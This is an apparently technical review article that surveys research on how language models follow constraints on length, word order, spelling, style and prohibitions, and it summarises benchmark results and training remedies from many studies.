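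*Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (Taguchi and Sproat, 2025) comes closest to testing how the rarity of a grammatical structure affects models' ability to produce it. Models rewrote 45 English sentences according to the rules of nine invented grammars, most of them inspired by real languages. English puts the subject first, then the verb, then the object. A Welsh-like grammar puts the verb first, so "the cat caught the fish" becomes "caught the cat the fish". Many languages have this order, but very few put the object before the subject, as some of the other grammars required.

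The models made more errors with rare word orders, although Taguchi and Sproat point out that these should in principle be no harder, since a model that can find the subject, verb and object can put them in any order. The correlation between rarity and errors was 0.29, so rarity accounts for only about 8% of the variation in errors. Three of the six models made no word-order errors in the grammars modelled on Welsh and Arabic, and all of them struggled with a deliberately difficult grammar that combined a rare word order with other unusual features.

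Better instructions recovered much of the lost accuracy for some models. When Taguchi and Sproat added a final review step with a summary of the grammar and four worked examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro's word-order errors fell from about 61 to 13 per hundred words, averaged over all nine grammars. GPT-4o-mini's fell only from 72 to 70. Gemini 2.5 Pro could evidently do the task once the instructions were clearer, while GPT-4o-mini had a more basic problem than unclear instructions.

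The experiment modestly supports the weaker version of the rarity argument. Models make more errors with unusual structures, and examples reduce those errors in models that can use them. But the experiment compared word orders by how common they are among the world's languages, not by how often they appear in the training text, and the rare orders came with other rules that may have caused some of the errors. The models were also transforming given sentences, which is a different task from writing freely with a particular construction.

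A cleaner test would not be hard to build using the constructions that Scivetti and colleagues studied. "Let alone" and "never mind" can play the same role in a sentence, but "let alone" is about seven to thirteen times as frequent in that role in a large corpus of American English. The test could ask for each construction by name, by description and with examples, and have people judge whether the sentences make sense. Models would probably do worse on "never mind" when the prompt only quotes the words, because the same words have a more common use. Only 31% of the occurrences of "never mind" in the researchers' sample were the scalar construction, and a model asked to use the phrase could comply with "Never mind, I'll do it myself".

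## Counts, length, order and spelling

Some requirements depend on the whole text, such as a length of exactly 50 words, a set number of verbs, the order in which required words appear or the absence of a letter. Models have more trouble with most of these than with requirements that a single phrase can satisfy, such as including "never mind" somewhere in the text. There are two competing explanations for this.

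### Why one phrase is not enough

A model satisfies a request to mention a lighthouse or use a grammatical construction as soon as it does so once. Similarly, it satisfies "at least 50 words" when it reaches the fiftieth word, and it can satisfy "at most 50 words" by stopping early. But to satisfy "exactly 50 words", it has to bring the text to a sensible end at the fiftieth word.

A model that has written 41 words of a 50-word description of a lighthouse needs to know that count to finish correctly. The text doesn't state it, and because the model processes tokens, even a perfect count of its input wouldn't give the number of words. The model also needs a continuation that ends naturally after nine more words. "The keeper, who" uses three of them and probably commits the sentence to more than six others. If the sentence turns out to need twelve words, a person would delete three adjectives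 from the opening, but the model can't change what it has already written.

Small counting errors also add up. If a model has a 1% chance of miscounting each word and its errors never cancel, its count is still right about 60% of the time after 50 words, but less than 1% of the time after 500.

### Exact and approximate length

Ashok and Póczos (2024) made an early comparison of style with structure in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model the openings of texts to continue and paid workers to score the style of the results from 1 to 10. When the prompt simply asked for positive sentiment, the model scored 8.11, compared with 8.04 for continuations that one of the researchers wrote. The model was also close to the human score on most other styles, though it lagged on irony.

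The same model followed structural instructions much less reliably. On one set of openings, it kept to between one and ten words 78% of the time, but wrote exactly ten words only 14% of the time and exactly five words 12%. It wrote exactly one sentence 88% of the time. Every output failed when the instruction was "exactly two verbs" or "exactly one noun".

Those two zeros may come from a faulty checker. On the same openings, "no pronouns" succeeded in every output, and all three results were identical for the three methods that Ashok and Póczos compared. A checker that never found a noun, a verb or a pronoun in any text would produce exactly this pattern. Miaschi and colleagues, also in 2024, reported 57.6% for Mistral 7B on verb counts, which is another reason to doubt the zeros, although they asked for single sentences. The word-count results are also poor, but they don't have this problem.

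*LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models with ten lengths from 16 to 8,192 words, each as an exact target, an upper limit and a lower limit. For exact targets, the score is 100 × *e*^(−2*d*) if the text is too long by a proportion *d*, and 100 × *e*^(−5*d*) if it is too short. A text therefore scores 82 if it is 10% too long and 61 if it is 10% too short.

| Model | Exactly | At most | At least |
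|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 75.4 | 99.5 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 61.3 | 96.5 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 97.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1 | 82.3 | 71.8 |

The upper and lower limits have their own scoring rules, so the columns are only roughly comparable, but the gap is what one would expect if models struggle to stop at an exact length. Lower limits are harder than upper ones mainly because some were very long. At 8,192 words, models on average stopped early or refused the task in more than 10% of their answers. *On Stable Long-Form Generation (2026)* describes a similar pattern for stories, where most models are reasonably accurate below 10,000 tokens but write too little beyond that. The models it names, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, are now old.

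Models are much better at changing length in the requested direction. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), seven models that process images as well as text wrote aesthetic critiques. With no length in the prompt, the models' averages ranged from 240 to 397 words, compared with 54 for human critiques. When the prompt asked for 30 to 60 words, the averages fell to between 48 and 118. Every model wrote much shorter critiques, but some still went far over the limit. The highest of these averages understate how long the critiques would have been, because the software cut answers off at 200 tokens, and one model's critiques ended mid-sentence 92% of the time.

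Misses of this kind tend to be systematic, a point that *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) makes about single prompts that specify both length and reading difficulty. A user can allow for a systematic error, for example by asking for 53 words to get 50, but the two constraints also interfere, because simplifying a passage changes its length.

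A change to the prompt can remove most of the error. Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, told models to write a number before every word, counting down from the requested length to zero. A program then deleted the numbers. With targets from 1 to 1,000 words, GPT-4.1 hit the exact length 1.9% of the time with an ordinary instruction and 94.2% of the time with the countdown. The model can use the last number in the text to write the next lower one, so it no longer has to track the count internally.

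The countdown has drawbacks, though. The reasoning model o4-mini improved only from 41.6% to 51.2%, partly because it sometimes refused or broke off after a few numbers. In a second test, with varied questions, GPT-4.1's exact matches rose from 9.7% to 74.9%, but another model's rating of its answers fell from 4.84 to 4.06. When GPT-4.1 first wrote a free draft and then rewrote it with the countdown, all in one response, the rating was 5.33 and the length was exact 66.9% of the time. This suggests the lower quality came from composing and counting at the same time.

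Models now follow some instructions that they used to fail. In Vasileva's tests of August 2026, the average pass rate for an exact number of sentences or paragraphs was 100% when the prompt contained no other constraint. Models have also become better at hitting exact word counts, at least when they can revise. Those results are covered with the explanations below because they are also evidence about the cause of the failures.

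### Required words in a required order

Using words in a given order requires planning ahead but almost no counting. *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) tested 36 models by giving them four words and asking for a sentence that used them in the order given. Its benchmark, Ordered CommonGen, has 192 sets of words, each presented in all 24 possible orders and with six wordings of the instruction, for 27,648 prompts.

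If a model must use the words "dog, catch, throw, frisbee" in that order, it can write "A dog leaps to catch a thrown frisbee", since other forms of a word count. If the order is "throw, dog, frisbee, catch", the obvious opening "The boy threw the frisbee" fails because "dog" has to come before "frisbee". "She would throw her dog a frisbee so he could catch it" works, but the model has to choose a construction with room for "dog" before writing the rest.

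The best model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, included the words 98.9% of the time and put them in the right order 74.4% of the time. For GPT-4o, the figures were 96.7% and 53.3%. When Sakai and colleagues removed the phrase "in the specified order", the Llama model's 74.4% fell to 19.0%, so the models were not simply overlooking the instruction. Two models with 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 and Llama 3.1, scored 66.8% and 41.2%, so size alone doesn't explain the differences.

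When models failed to follow the specified order, they often wrote the most natural sentence instead. Gemini Flash repeated itself so often across the different orders that only 76% of its sentences were distinct. Specifying an order also made the large Llama model's sentences harder to predict for GPT-2 XL, an older model used as a rough measure of fluency. A person would probably write slightly awkward sentences for some of the 24 orders too.

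All 36 models date from 2024 or earlier. In newer results, the strongest models do much better on a related task that requires given words to appear in particular positions or at the end of particular sentences.

### Letters and syllables

Spelling constraints would be difficult even for a model that could plan and revise perfectly, because it receives text as numbered tokens. A program splits the text into these tokens, and the model starts from a list of learned values for each token's number. If "lighthouse" is a single token, its number doesn't indicate that the word contains a *g*. The model can only have learned this from its training text, such as passages in which people spell words out.

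Syllables are further removed from written text than letters are, because they depend on pronunciation. "Idea" has four letters and three syllables, while "through" has seven letters and one syllable. To write a line of exactly seven syllables, a model has to get each word's syllable count right and, as with any exact length, keep a running total and find a phrase that ends on the seventh.

Xie and Lee cite experiments from 2024 in which models' accuracy at counting letters rose from under 10% to between 90% and 98% when researchers made every character its own token and had the models reason step by step. This fits the idea that tokens hide spelling, but the researchers made both changes at once, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. Counting the letters in a given word is also easier than finding words that satisfy a rule about letters.

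Some spelling constraints are much easier for models than others. Vasileva tested 15 models with one constraint per prompt, and their average pass rate was 99% for acrostics, in which the first letters of the sentences spell a word, but 47% for lipograms, which avoid a certain letter. Only the first word of each sentence has to fit an acrostic, and a model can easily learn which letter a word starts with from dictionaries and alphabetical lists. A lipogram restricts every word in the text, and Vasileva banned letters of middling to high frequency. A ban on *h*, for example, rules out "the".

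When a lipogram failed, the violation usually came early, at a median of 8% of the way through the text. Vasileva concludes that models run into common words that contain the letter rather than gradually losing track of the rule. A high, steady risk of error in every word would also produce early violations, so the position can't fully explain the failures, but it makes forgetting an unlikely cause. The average also hides large differences between models. GPT-5.5 had a pass rate of 98.4% across all constraint types, which leaves little room for failures with letters.

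Another obstacle is that the words that satisfy a spelling rule may have low default probabilities. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) studies this with the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, a puzzle in which players form words from a small set of letters and must include one particular letter in every word. A model can assign a low probability to a valid answer because its combination of letters is unusual. Even if the model has learned the word's spelling, the instruction must still raise the word's probability above that of more familiar but invalid words.

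### Planning and perception

Models may fail at length and counts because they don't plan. On this explanation, a model can track how much it has written, but it starts sentences without working out where they will end. Another possible explanation is that the model can't detect the quantity at all, so planning wouldn't help.

A model that can write a draft, count it with a tool and revise should succeed whether its problem is planning or perception, because the finished draft removes the need to foresee the ending and the tool supplies the count. To tell the two explanations apart, a test has to give the model only part of this help. Revision should work without a tool if the problem is planning, and a running count should work without revision if the problem is perception.

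A running count helps a great deal. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three small models estimate the length of their own summaries, and the errors grew with the length of the text. Llama 3.1 8B was better with words than with tokens, both when estimating length and when writing to a requested length. The researchers then interrupted the models at the end of each sentence and inserted the true count so far. The share of Qwen3-8B's summaries within ten words of the target rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its short biographies with exactly the right number of sentences rose from 26% to 98%.

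The models did not revise their text in these tests, so the result favours perception as the explanation, as does Xie and Lee's countdown. It is not conclusive, because a running count also makes planning easier. A model needs both the count and the target to work out how many words remain.

Self-reported word counts are weaker evidence than they seem. In the 2025 benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, models exceeded short targets but reported fewer words than they had written, and fell short of long targets but reported more. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the requested number even when its text was a different length. The models may be poor at counting, but they may also be reporting the requested length without counting at all.

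The main evidence that perception is not the whole explanation comes from *LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026). Training small models only to count the words in their own texts hardly changed how well they followed length instructions. Qwen2.5-3B's length score went from 46.0 to 46.8, and Llama 3.2 3B's from 40.9 to 40.7. Rewarding the models for hitting the requested length raised these scores to 54.1 and 64.0, and training on both tasks raised them to 66.4 and 69.8. Counting practice evidently helps once the model also learns to write to a requested length.

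The same study found that a simple statistical model could estimate the length of a finished answer from Qwen2.5-7B's internal values at the last token, as early as the second layer. The model therefore contains some information about length, whether or not it uses it. From about the tenth layer onwards, values at the first token also predicted the eventual length. This suggests that the model plans the length in advance, though the result may partly reflect the number in the prompt.

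Word order is also a problem for the perception account. Noticing that "frisbee" came before "dog" requires no counting, yet the models in the Ordered CommonGen tests got the order wrong at least a quarter of the time. Those failures probably come from not planning ahead, a strong tendency to write natural sentences, or both.

Revising without a tool produces mixed results. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned before answering, it drafted a text, counted the words and rewrote it, which helped somewhat with short targets but failed with long ones. Vasileva had three models check and revise answers to prompts with up to twelve constraints. Joint compliance did not rise for Claude 4.7 Opus, but it rose by 3.7 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A complete draft should have helped more if planning were the main problem, although most of these constraints did not concern length.

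*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the full combination of draft, count and revision. In one set of 480 tasks, 19 models had to write a text with an exact number of words that included certain phrases. In another, they had to use required words, often in set positions. After each attempt, a program listed every remaining violation, including the current and requested word counts, and the model had up to eight revisions to correct them. The table gives the final success rates for nine of the models.

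| Model | Exact length with required phrases | Required words and positions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.1% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.1% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.6% | 35.4% |

Exact length is essentially solved for the two strongest models under these conditions, as both explanations predict. Neither explains why Qwen3.7 Plus still failed on length more than half the time when it had a complete draft, a correct count and eight chances, or why Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, did better than several much newer ones.

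The models that fail seem unable to make edits of the right size. Jiang and colleagues gave different models the same drafts to revise, and Llama 3.1 8B beat three other small models by 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points, so its advantage did not come from better first attempts. They also varied the requested change while keeping the draft fixed. One Qwen3 model typically left the word count unchanged whether the instruction was to cut ten words or add twenty. Qwen3 32B tended to cut too many words when shortening the text and add too few when lengthening it.

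Of the models' failed attempts to write to an exact length, 84.8% included a draft identical to an earlier one, and 55.4% ended with three identical drafts in a row. Deleting the earlier drafts and feedback from the conversation made Llama 3.1 8B much more likely to write a different draft, but raised its final success rate in such cases by only 10.8 percentage points, to 21.7%.

Models seem to miss an exact length in one pass mainly because they perceive the length of their own text poorly, since a visible count helps so much. Some models fail even with a perfect count, so perception can't be the whole problem, and it has little to do with word order. A user who wants exactly 200 words from a weak model may do better with a running count during writing than with repeated corrections afterwards.

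### Frequencies across many outputs

Some instructions, such as "Answer heads 30% of the time and tails otherwise," describe a set of outputs, so no single answer can satisfy or violate them. A checker needs many answers to the same prompt, and can still only estimate the frequency. Out of 100 answers, a model that complies perfectly will usually give between 21 and 39 heads. Estimating the frequency to within three percentage points takes about 900 answers.

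The model complies if it gives "heads" a probability of 0.3 when it answers and the software draws at random from the model's probabilities. With greedy decoding, the software always picks the likelier word, so even a model with perfect probabilities would answer "tails" every time. Many applications also use a setting called *temperature*, written *T*, which raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of heads becomes

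*0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²) ≈ 0.16*

and the user gets heads about half as often as requested, through no fault of the model.

Drafting and revising can't help here, because either answer is acceptable on its own. If each request starts a new conversation, the model also has no access to its earlier answers, so it can't make up for a run of tails. A tool helps by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. The model then answers "heads" if the number is below 0.3 and "tails" otherwise, so the task becomes an ordinary instruction about one output.

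Asking for 100 coin tosses with 30 heads in a single answer also turns the task into a count constraint, like a request for a certain number of verbs, which a program can check from one text. A model could produce exactly 30 heads in that list and still output "tails" every time someone asks it for a single toss.

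## Tone, style and degree

Models nearly always follow a request for a formal tone but often miss a request for exactly 100 words, even though both apply to the whole text. Some style requests are harder, and models often fail when asked to make a text slightly more formal without changing anything else.

### Why "be formal" is the easier request

A model can make a text formal in many ways, such as avoiding contractions, choosing longer words or opening with a polite greeting. Readers will still judge a text formal if it has one casual phrase among twenty formal ones, whereas a single extra word is enough to miss an exact word count. A formal opening also helps keep the rest formal, since an email that begins "Dear Professor Lindqvist" rarely slides into slang.

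Tests of broad style also tend to be easy to pass. In the test by Purpura and colleagues, for example, a neutral score for tone was enough. A model that tries to write formally can therefore pass with a wide range of tones.

Suppose someone wants a slightly more formal version of "Can't make it tonight, sorry". "Sorry, I can't make it tonight" would probably be enough. A model may well write "I regret that I am unable to attend this evening", which is more formal but also twice as long, harder to read and rather cold.

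To make a text slightly more formal, a model has to estimate how formal the original is, how large a change "slightly" means and when to stop. Formality has no agreed unit, so the size of the change may not match what the user intended. The model also has to avoid making the text longer or more difficult, since length and difficulty tend to rise with formality in its training data.

### A request as an arrow

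*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) measures these two failures separately. It scores every text on four properties, rescaled so that 0 and 1 mark the ends of the normal range in 8,303 news articles, Reddit posts, novel chapters and plot summaries.

| Property | Measure | Value at 0 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty | US school grade, estimated from words per sentence and syllables per word | 2.8 | 12.9 |
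| Formality | Nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, weighed against pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections | 40.4 | 69.1 |
| Lexical diversity | Average number of words before repetition passes a set threshold | 44.8 | 128.5 |
| Length | Number of words | 78 | 1,509 |

Each text is then a point with four coordinates, and a request to rewrite it is an arrow from the source text *s* to a goal *g*. The model's output *o* is a third point, and its distance from the goal is the *steering error*. This error has a part that lies along the arrow and a part at right angles to it. *Miscalibration* means going too far or not far enough in the requested direction, and the part at right angles captures side effects:

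*steering error = ‖g − o‖*

*miscalibration = ‖part of (g − o) along the arrow‖ / ‖g − s‖*

*side effects = ‖part of (g − o) at right angles to the arrow‖ / ‖o − s‖*

A hypothetical text has a formality of 0.3 and a reading difficulty of 0.4, about grade 7. A user asks for it to be slightly more formal, with a target formality of 0.4 and no change in difficulty. The model's rewrite has a formality of 0.7 and a difficulty of 0.7, about grade 10. Both values are 0.3 above their targets, so the steering error is √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42. Miscalibration is the overshoot in the requested direction divided by the requested change, or 0.3/0.1 = 3. The text moved a total of √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5. The 0.3 change in difficulty was at right angles to the request, so the side effects are 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

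If the model had returned the source unchanged, the steering error would have been only 0.1 and the miscalibration 1, with no side effects. When the requested change is small, leaving the text alone can therefore score better than trying to make the change.

The main test had 2,048 requests, each changing three of the four properties by between 0.1 and 0.7. The prompts used "slightly" for changes below 0.2, "much" for changes above 0.5 and no modifier in between. For scoring, Chang and colleagues sorted the requested and actual values into the same bands, so a model wouldn't lose points for choosing a different amount within "slightly". The worked example leaves out this step.

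The median steering error was 0.452 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.429 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.770 for random values. Larger models were better calibrated, with a median miscalibration of 0.455 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B. Side effects hardly improved with size, and the lowest median was 0.718, for Llama 3.3 70B. This score is the sine of the angle between the requested change and the actual one, so even the best model's changes were typically about 46 degrees away from the requested direction. A random direction in four dimensions would typically score about 0.91.

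"Side effects" is a slightly misleading name for this figure, because the 0.718 includes both unrequested changes and requested changes made in the wrong proportions. If a user asks for changes to three properties and the model changes only one, the formula counts the part of that change at right angles to the requested direction as a side effect, even though everything the user wanted to keep stayed the same.

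Reading difficulty and formality give cleaner evidence. When prompts asked for harder text without mentioning formality, Llama 3.3 70B also made the text more formal. Its median steering error was lower when prompts asked for both properties to move in the same direction (0.404) than when they asked for opposite directions (0.535), as in "harder to read and less formal". GPT-4.1, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models had the same problem. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have improved.

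### What prompting, sampling and training repaired

Chang and colleagues tested several prompt wordings on Llama 3.1 8B. One included an instruction to change nothing else, even if the result sounded awkward. This reduced side effects slightly but made the model worse at the requested change. Without that instruction, and with concrete suggestions such as combining short sentences or using fewer contractions, the median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444. Side effects stayed high with every wording. An instruction to leave everything else alone probably makes a model more conservative in all its edits, including the requested one.

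Sampling several outputs and keeping the one with the lowest steering error worked better. With four attempts per request, Llama 3.1 8B reached a median error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's with one attempt, and its side effects fell to 0.673. The model could therefore produce better rewrites, but seldom did. Each doubling of the number of attempts, up to 128, lowered the median error by at most 0.031. The method also requires measuring the requested property in each output, which is easy for length and much harder for warmth.

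The last remedy was *reinforcement learning*, further training that rewards a model for better outputs, in this case those with a low steering error. Chang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on a simpler version of the task, which covered only reading difficulty and formality and requested a change to just one of them. The table gives averages on new texts.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
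|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained only to avoid miscalibration | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained only to avoid side effects | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained on the full steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Before training, the model's output was on average about as far off in the requested direction as an unchanged text, which has a miscalibration of exactly 1. In 13.2% of cases, the model returned the source word for word. Training ended this copying and made a single attempt much more accurate than the best of 128 had been, but it did not reduce side effects. The two middle rows of training results show that rewarding only half the goal improved the score for that half and worsened the other.

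In one successful case, the request was to make a Reddit post more formal but easier to read. The untrained model turned "i know x from high school" into a sentence about "the individual in question", and its longer words alone raised the reading level by about seven school grades. The trained model also used longer words, but it cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5, which more than offset the effect of the longer words.

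Another result is only weak evidence that the trained model controls difficulty and formality more independently, although Chang and colleagues take it as a sign of this. Before training, side effects were worse when a request moved the two properties in opposite directions (0.330) than when it moved them together (0.216). Training almost closed this gap, but mostly because side effects rose to 0.322 for same-direction requests, while they fell only to 0.317 for opposite-direction ones. Some of that rise may reflect the end of copying, which had kept side effects artificially low.

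### Two styles at once

In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) prompted models for a text at one of five levels of a concept such as humour, from none to the maximum. Once a model had written a text for every level, GPT-4.1 compared the texts in pairs and picked the one in each pair with more of the concept. The researchers ranked the texts from these comparisons and used the Spearman correlation to compare the ranking with the requested order.

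The researchers then added a second concept at a random level. They chose pairs that ought to be independent; for example, a text could be very polite and not at all clear. The table gives the results for short arguments on 75 claims. The first number in each cell is the correlation for the concept alone, and the second is the correlation with the other concept added.

| Concept, with the added one in brackets | Llama 3.2 11B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B |
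|---|---|---|---|
| Humour (persuasiveness) | 0.76 → 0.54 | 0.95 → 0.83 | 0.92 → 0.88 |
| Persuasiveness (humour) | 0.81 → 0.52 | 0.98 → 0.76 | 0.96 → 0.81 |
| Clarity (politeness) | −0.02 → −0.05 | 0.52 → 0.12 | 0.65 → 0.63 |
| Politeness (clarity) | 0.76 → 0.77 | 0.95 → 0.80 | 0.93 → 0.84 |
| Formality (assertiveness) | 0.92 → 0.41 | 0.98 → 0.92 | 0.99 → 0.94 |
| Assertiveness (formality) | 0.75 → 0.45 | 0.99 → 0.85 | 0.98 → 0.93 |

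When controlling a single concept, Gemma and Qwen scored close to perfect on everything except clarity. This is compatible with the poor results for rewriting, because a rank correlation measures only whether the outputs are in the right order, not how much they differ. Five arguments that are each slightly funnier than the last get a perfect score, even if the funniest is barely amusing.

Adding a second concept lowered nearly all the correlations. Llama's control over formality fell by more than half, while Qwen's control over most concepts fell only a little, so the paper's title overstates the problem for Qwen. Llama's correlation for formality was still only 0.56 when all five arguments had the same requested level of assertiveness, so random variation in the second concept is not the only cause of the drop.

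Clarity was hard to control even by itself. Chat models normally write clearly and have probably had little training in writing deliberately unclear arguments, so the five versions may have been about equally clear. The kind of text also matters. In stories, Gemma's correlation for clarity was 0.92, though it dropped to 0.29 when politeness was added. Labroo and colleagues tested no model with more than 14 billion parameters, and the smallest models generally did worse than those in the table, so larger models may well handle two concepts better.

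### Formal and informal

If models learn a particular manner in training, requests that go against it should be harder to follow than requests that agree with it. The best evidence comes from *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, October 2026), which is mainly about steering style through a model's internal activations but also measures how well nine models follow plain prompts.

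One prompt asked for a formal answer in precise, professional language, and another for an informal answer in a relaxed, conversational style. The questions were in nine languages. A judge model, Qwen3-8B, rated each answer's register (level of formality) and relevance from 0 to 2. The final score, out of 100, is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either rating is low.

| Model | Asked to be formal | Asked to be informal |
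|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100.0 | 76.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100.0 | 73.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98.9 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100.0 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.7 | 28.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 97.4 | 28.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.6 | 27.6 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 100.0 | 22.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0 | 16.3 |
| Average | 99.2 | 41.5 |

If the register scale is simply reversed for informal requests, a neutral and fully relevant answer would score about 67. The average was only 41.5, so the judge must have rated many answers as formal even though the prompt asked for informal ones.

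Training would explain well why chat models are worse at following instructions to write informally than formally. Developers train them on careful, helpful answers, which are mostly serious and fairly formal, so the models tend to write formally by default, and an instruction to be informal has to overcome that tendency. Humorous answers also scored lower than serious ones, averaging 83.9 against 98.2. Differences in training data would explain the differences between developers. Lack of ability is an unlikely explanation, because the larger model in every family did worse than the smaller one, though it has surely learned at least as much casual language.

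Models do respond to requests to be less formal. In tests by Labroo and colleagues, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models put the five levels of formality in nearly perfect order. But models probably start from a formal default and don't move far enough from it, which would bias their writing toward formality. Cheng and colleagues recorded an extreme case in which Qwen3-4B barely changed its story after being told four times that it was too formal.

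Testing this explanation would require asking the same questions with no style instruction, and Gurgurov and colleagues do not report doing so. If the answers still scored, say, 95 for formality, the near-perfect 99.2 would mostly reflect the models' default and be weak evidence of control. It would also help to test current frontier models, because all nine models in the study date from 2024.

### Disagreement about the scale

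Part of the formal–informal gap may come from the judge, which is instructed to rate how "formal and polite" a text is. A relaxed answer full of contractions can still be polite. In Japanese and Korean, formality and politeness are especially hard to separate, because even a casual reply to a stranger normally uses polite verb forms. The judge may therefore have scored some answers as neutral or formal that a user would accept as informal. But the same judge scored all nine models, so this can hardly explain why one scored 16 and another 76.

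The same concern applies to every result on style. A classifier, a model or a formula has to measure how formal a text is, and if its standard for "formal" or "slightly" differs from that of the model under test, a model that followed the instruction will be scored as failing. Two people could easily disagree about "slightly more formal" in the same way.

Chang and colleagues chose formulas over model judges for this reason. A formula always gives the same result and anyone can check it, so an inconsistent judge can't be the source of the error. They also asked Llama 3.1 8B which of two versions of a text had more of each property. Its answers matched the formulas 84% of the time on length, 73% on formality and on reading difficulty, and 67% on lexical diversity. Some of the mismatch surely comes from the judge's errors, since it was wrong about length fairly often. But if a formula and a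 reader can give different answers about which text is more formal, their answers about how much more formal it is will differ even more.

The formulas also give some odd scores. After reinforcement learning, Llama 3.1 8B made one news story less formal by changing "thrust into the limelight" to "totally getting roasted" and adding similar filler throughout. The story's average sentence length grew from 23 to 33 words, and its estimated reading difficulty rose from grade 9.9 to 12.6. Few readers would call the new version almost three school grades harder, although long sentences do make a text harder to read.

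Labroo and colleagues largely avoid the problem of units because their judge only has to rank texts. They report that human raters agreed with it fairly well. A judge can still confuse two concepts. GPT-4.1 may rank an argument lower for persuasiveness because it contains jokes, even when the model that wrote it followed both instructions. Jokes may also make arguments less persuasive to people, in which case humour and persuasiveness are less independent than the researchers assume.

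Gurgurov and colleagues had two larger models judge the same answers, and these agreed with the original judge on 91 to 93% of items across everything the study measured. This suggests that random mistakes were few, but it doesn't address the confusion of formality and politeness, which larger models would share if they worked from the same instructions.

The objection is stronger against miscalibration than against side effects. Reinforcement learning with rewards based on the formulas cut Llama 3.1 8B's miscalibration by 70%, although the instructions were no clearer. The model presumably learned which formula values correspond to "slightly" and "much", but part of the gain came from no longer copying the source. Side effects did not fall, so learning the scale was not enough to remove them.

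A user who can't retrain a model can still define the scale more clearly in the prompt. Chang and colleagues found that concrete editing suggestions improved calibration, and Cheng and colleagues found that worked examples helped some of the small models they tested. For the message about tonight, "keep it to one short sentence and keep the word 'sorry'" would make "I regret that I am unable to attend" a much less likely result.

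## Prohibitions: telling a model what to leave out

A *prohibition* is an instruction to leave something out of a text, such as a word, a punctuation mark or a kind of list. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of prompts in software code, found at least one negative instruction in about 31% of them. Many of these instructions target models' known habits, such as wordiness. People rarely forbid what a model wouldn't write anyway, so prohibitions tend to concern things the model is likely to write by default.

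### The argument that naming a word makes it likelier

Some researchers suspect that prohibitions backfire. The idea comes from the psychologist Daniel Wegner, whose *ironic process theory* concerns people who try not to think of something, such as a white bear. To check that they are succeeding, they have to keep the white bear in mind, which makes the thought more accessible. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) argues that something similar happens when a prompt tells a model not to reveal an answer. Spelled out for a banned word, the argument goes like this:

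1. A ban on a word usually names it, so the prompt contains the word.
2. Words in the prompt make the same words and related ones more likely later in the text.
3. To avoid the word, the model needs some internal representation of it.
4. The "not" in the instruction doesn't fully cancel these effects.
5. The model is therefore more likely to write the word than if nobody had mentioned it.

The first step is true of most bans, and the second is a tendency with exceptions. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on one exception, a component of the small model GPT-2 that makes some words less likely once they have appeared.

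There is good evidence for the third step. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) measured how easily a concept could be recovered from a model's internal values. Recovery was easiest when the prompt mentioned the concept, somewhat harder when the prompt banned it, and much harder when the concept was absent. But a model also needs to represent a word to make it less likely, so this evidence doesn't favour the view that a ban backfires over the view that it works.

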